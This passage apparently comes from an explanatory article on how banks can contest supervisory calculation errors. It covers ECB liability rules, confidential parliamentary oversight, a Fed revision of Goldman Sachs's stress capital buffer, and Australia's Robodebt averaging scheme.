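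If the case takes two years, the bank will have lost about €24 million. Even if it wins, it may not be compensated, because EU law requires the ECB to pay for damage only if it committed a sufficiently serious breach, and an honest data error might not qualify. The validators' ignored warning would help the bank's claim. US law protects supervisors even more. In 1991 the Supreme Court rejected a shareholder's claim for damages over how federal regulators had overseen a savings bank, because their choices involved policy judgement.

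The head of the Supervisory Board would also have to answer to the European Parliament, but couldn't discuss an individual bank at a public hearing. EU rules allow confidential talks about such cases with the leaders of the economic committee, who could ask how many other banks the error affected, which the court case wouldn't reveal.

Outsiders can't tell how often errors like this happen, because supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential. In the United States, a bank generally may not disclose its own supervisory rating. A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that errors are rare.

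Stress tests are more open, and a bank can successfully challenge a requirement based on their models. In August 2024 the Fed lowered Goldman Sachs's stress capital buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 per cent after the bank asked it to reconsider its treatment of some past expenses. For a bank with $700 billion of risk-weighted assets, that difference is $1.4 billion of capital. Most of the Fed's stress test models are not machine learning, but Goldman was able to get the correction because it knew enough about the calculation to identify what was wrong.

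Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme shows what can happen when people don't get that chance. From 2015 to 2019, the government used simple arithmetic, not AI, to average people's annual income evenly over the year, and demanded money back from those whose benefits didn't match. Many recipients had to find old payslips to prove that the calculation was wrong. In 2019 the government conceded in court that such averages alone couldn't establish a debt, and it later cancelled or repaid more than A$1.7 billion. A bank is in a much stronger position than those recipients because it has lawyers and its own accounts, but it still has to know which figure to dispute.
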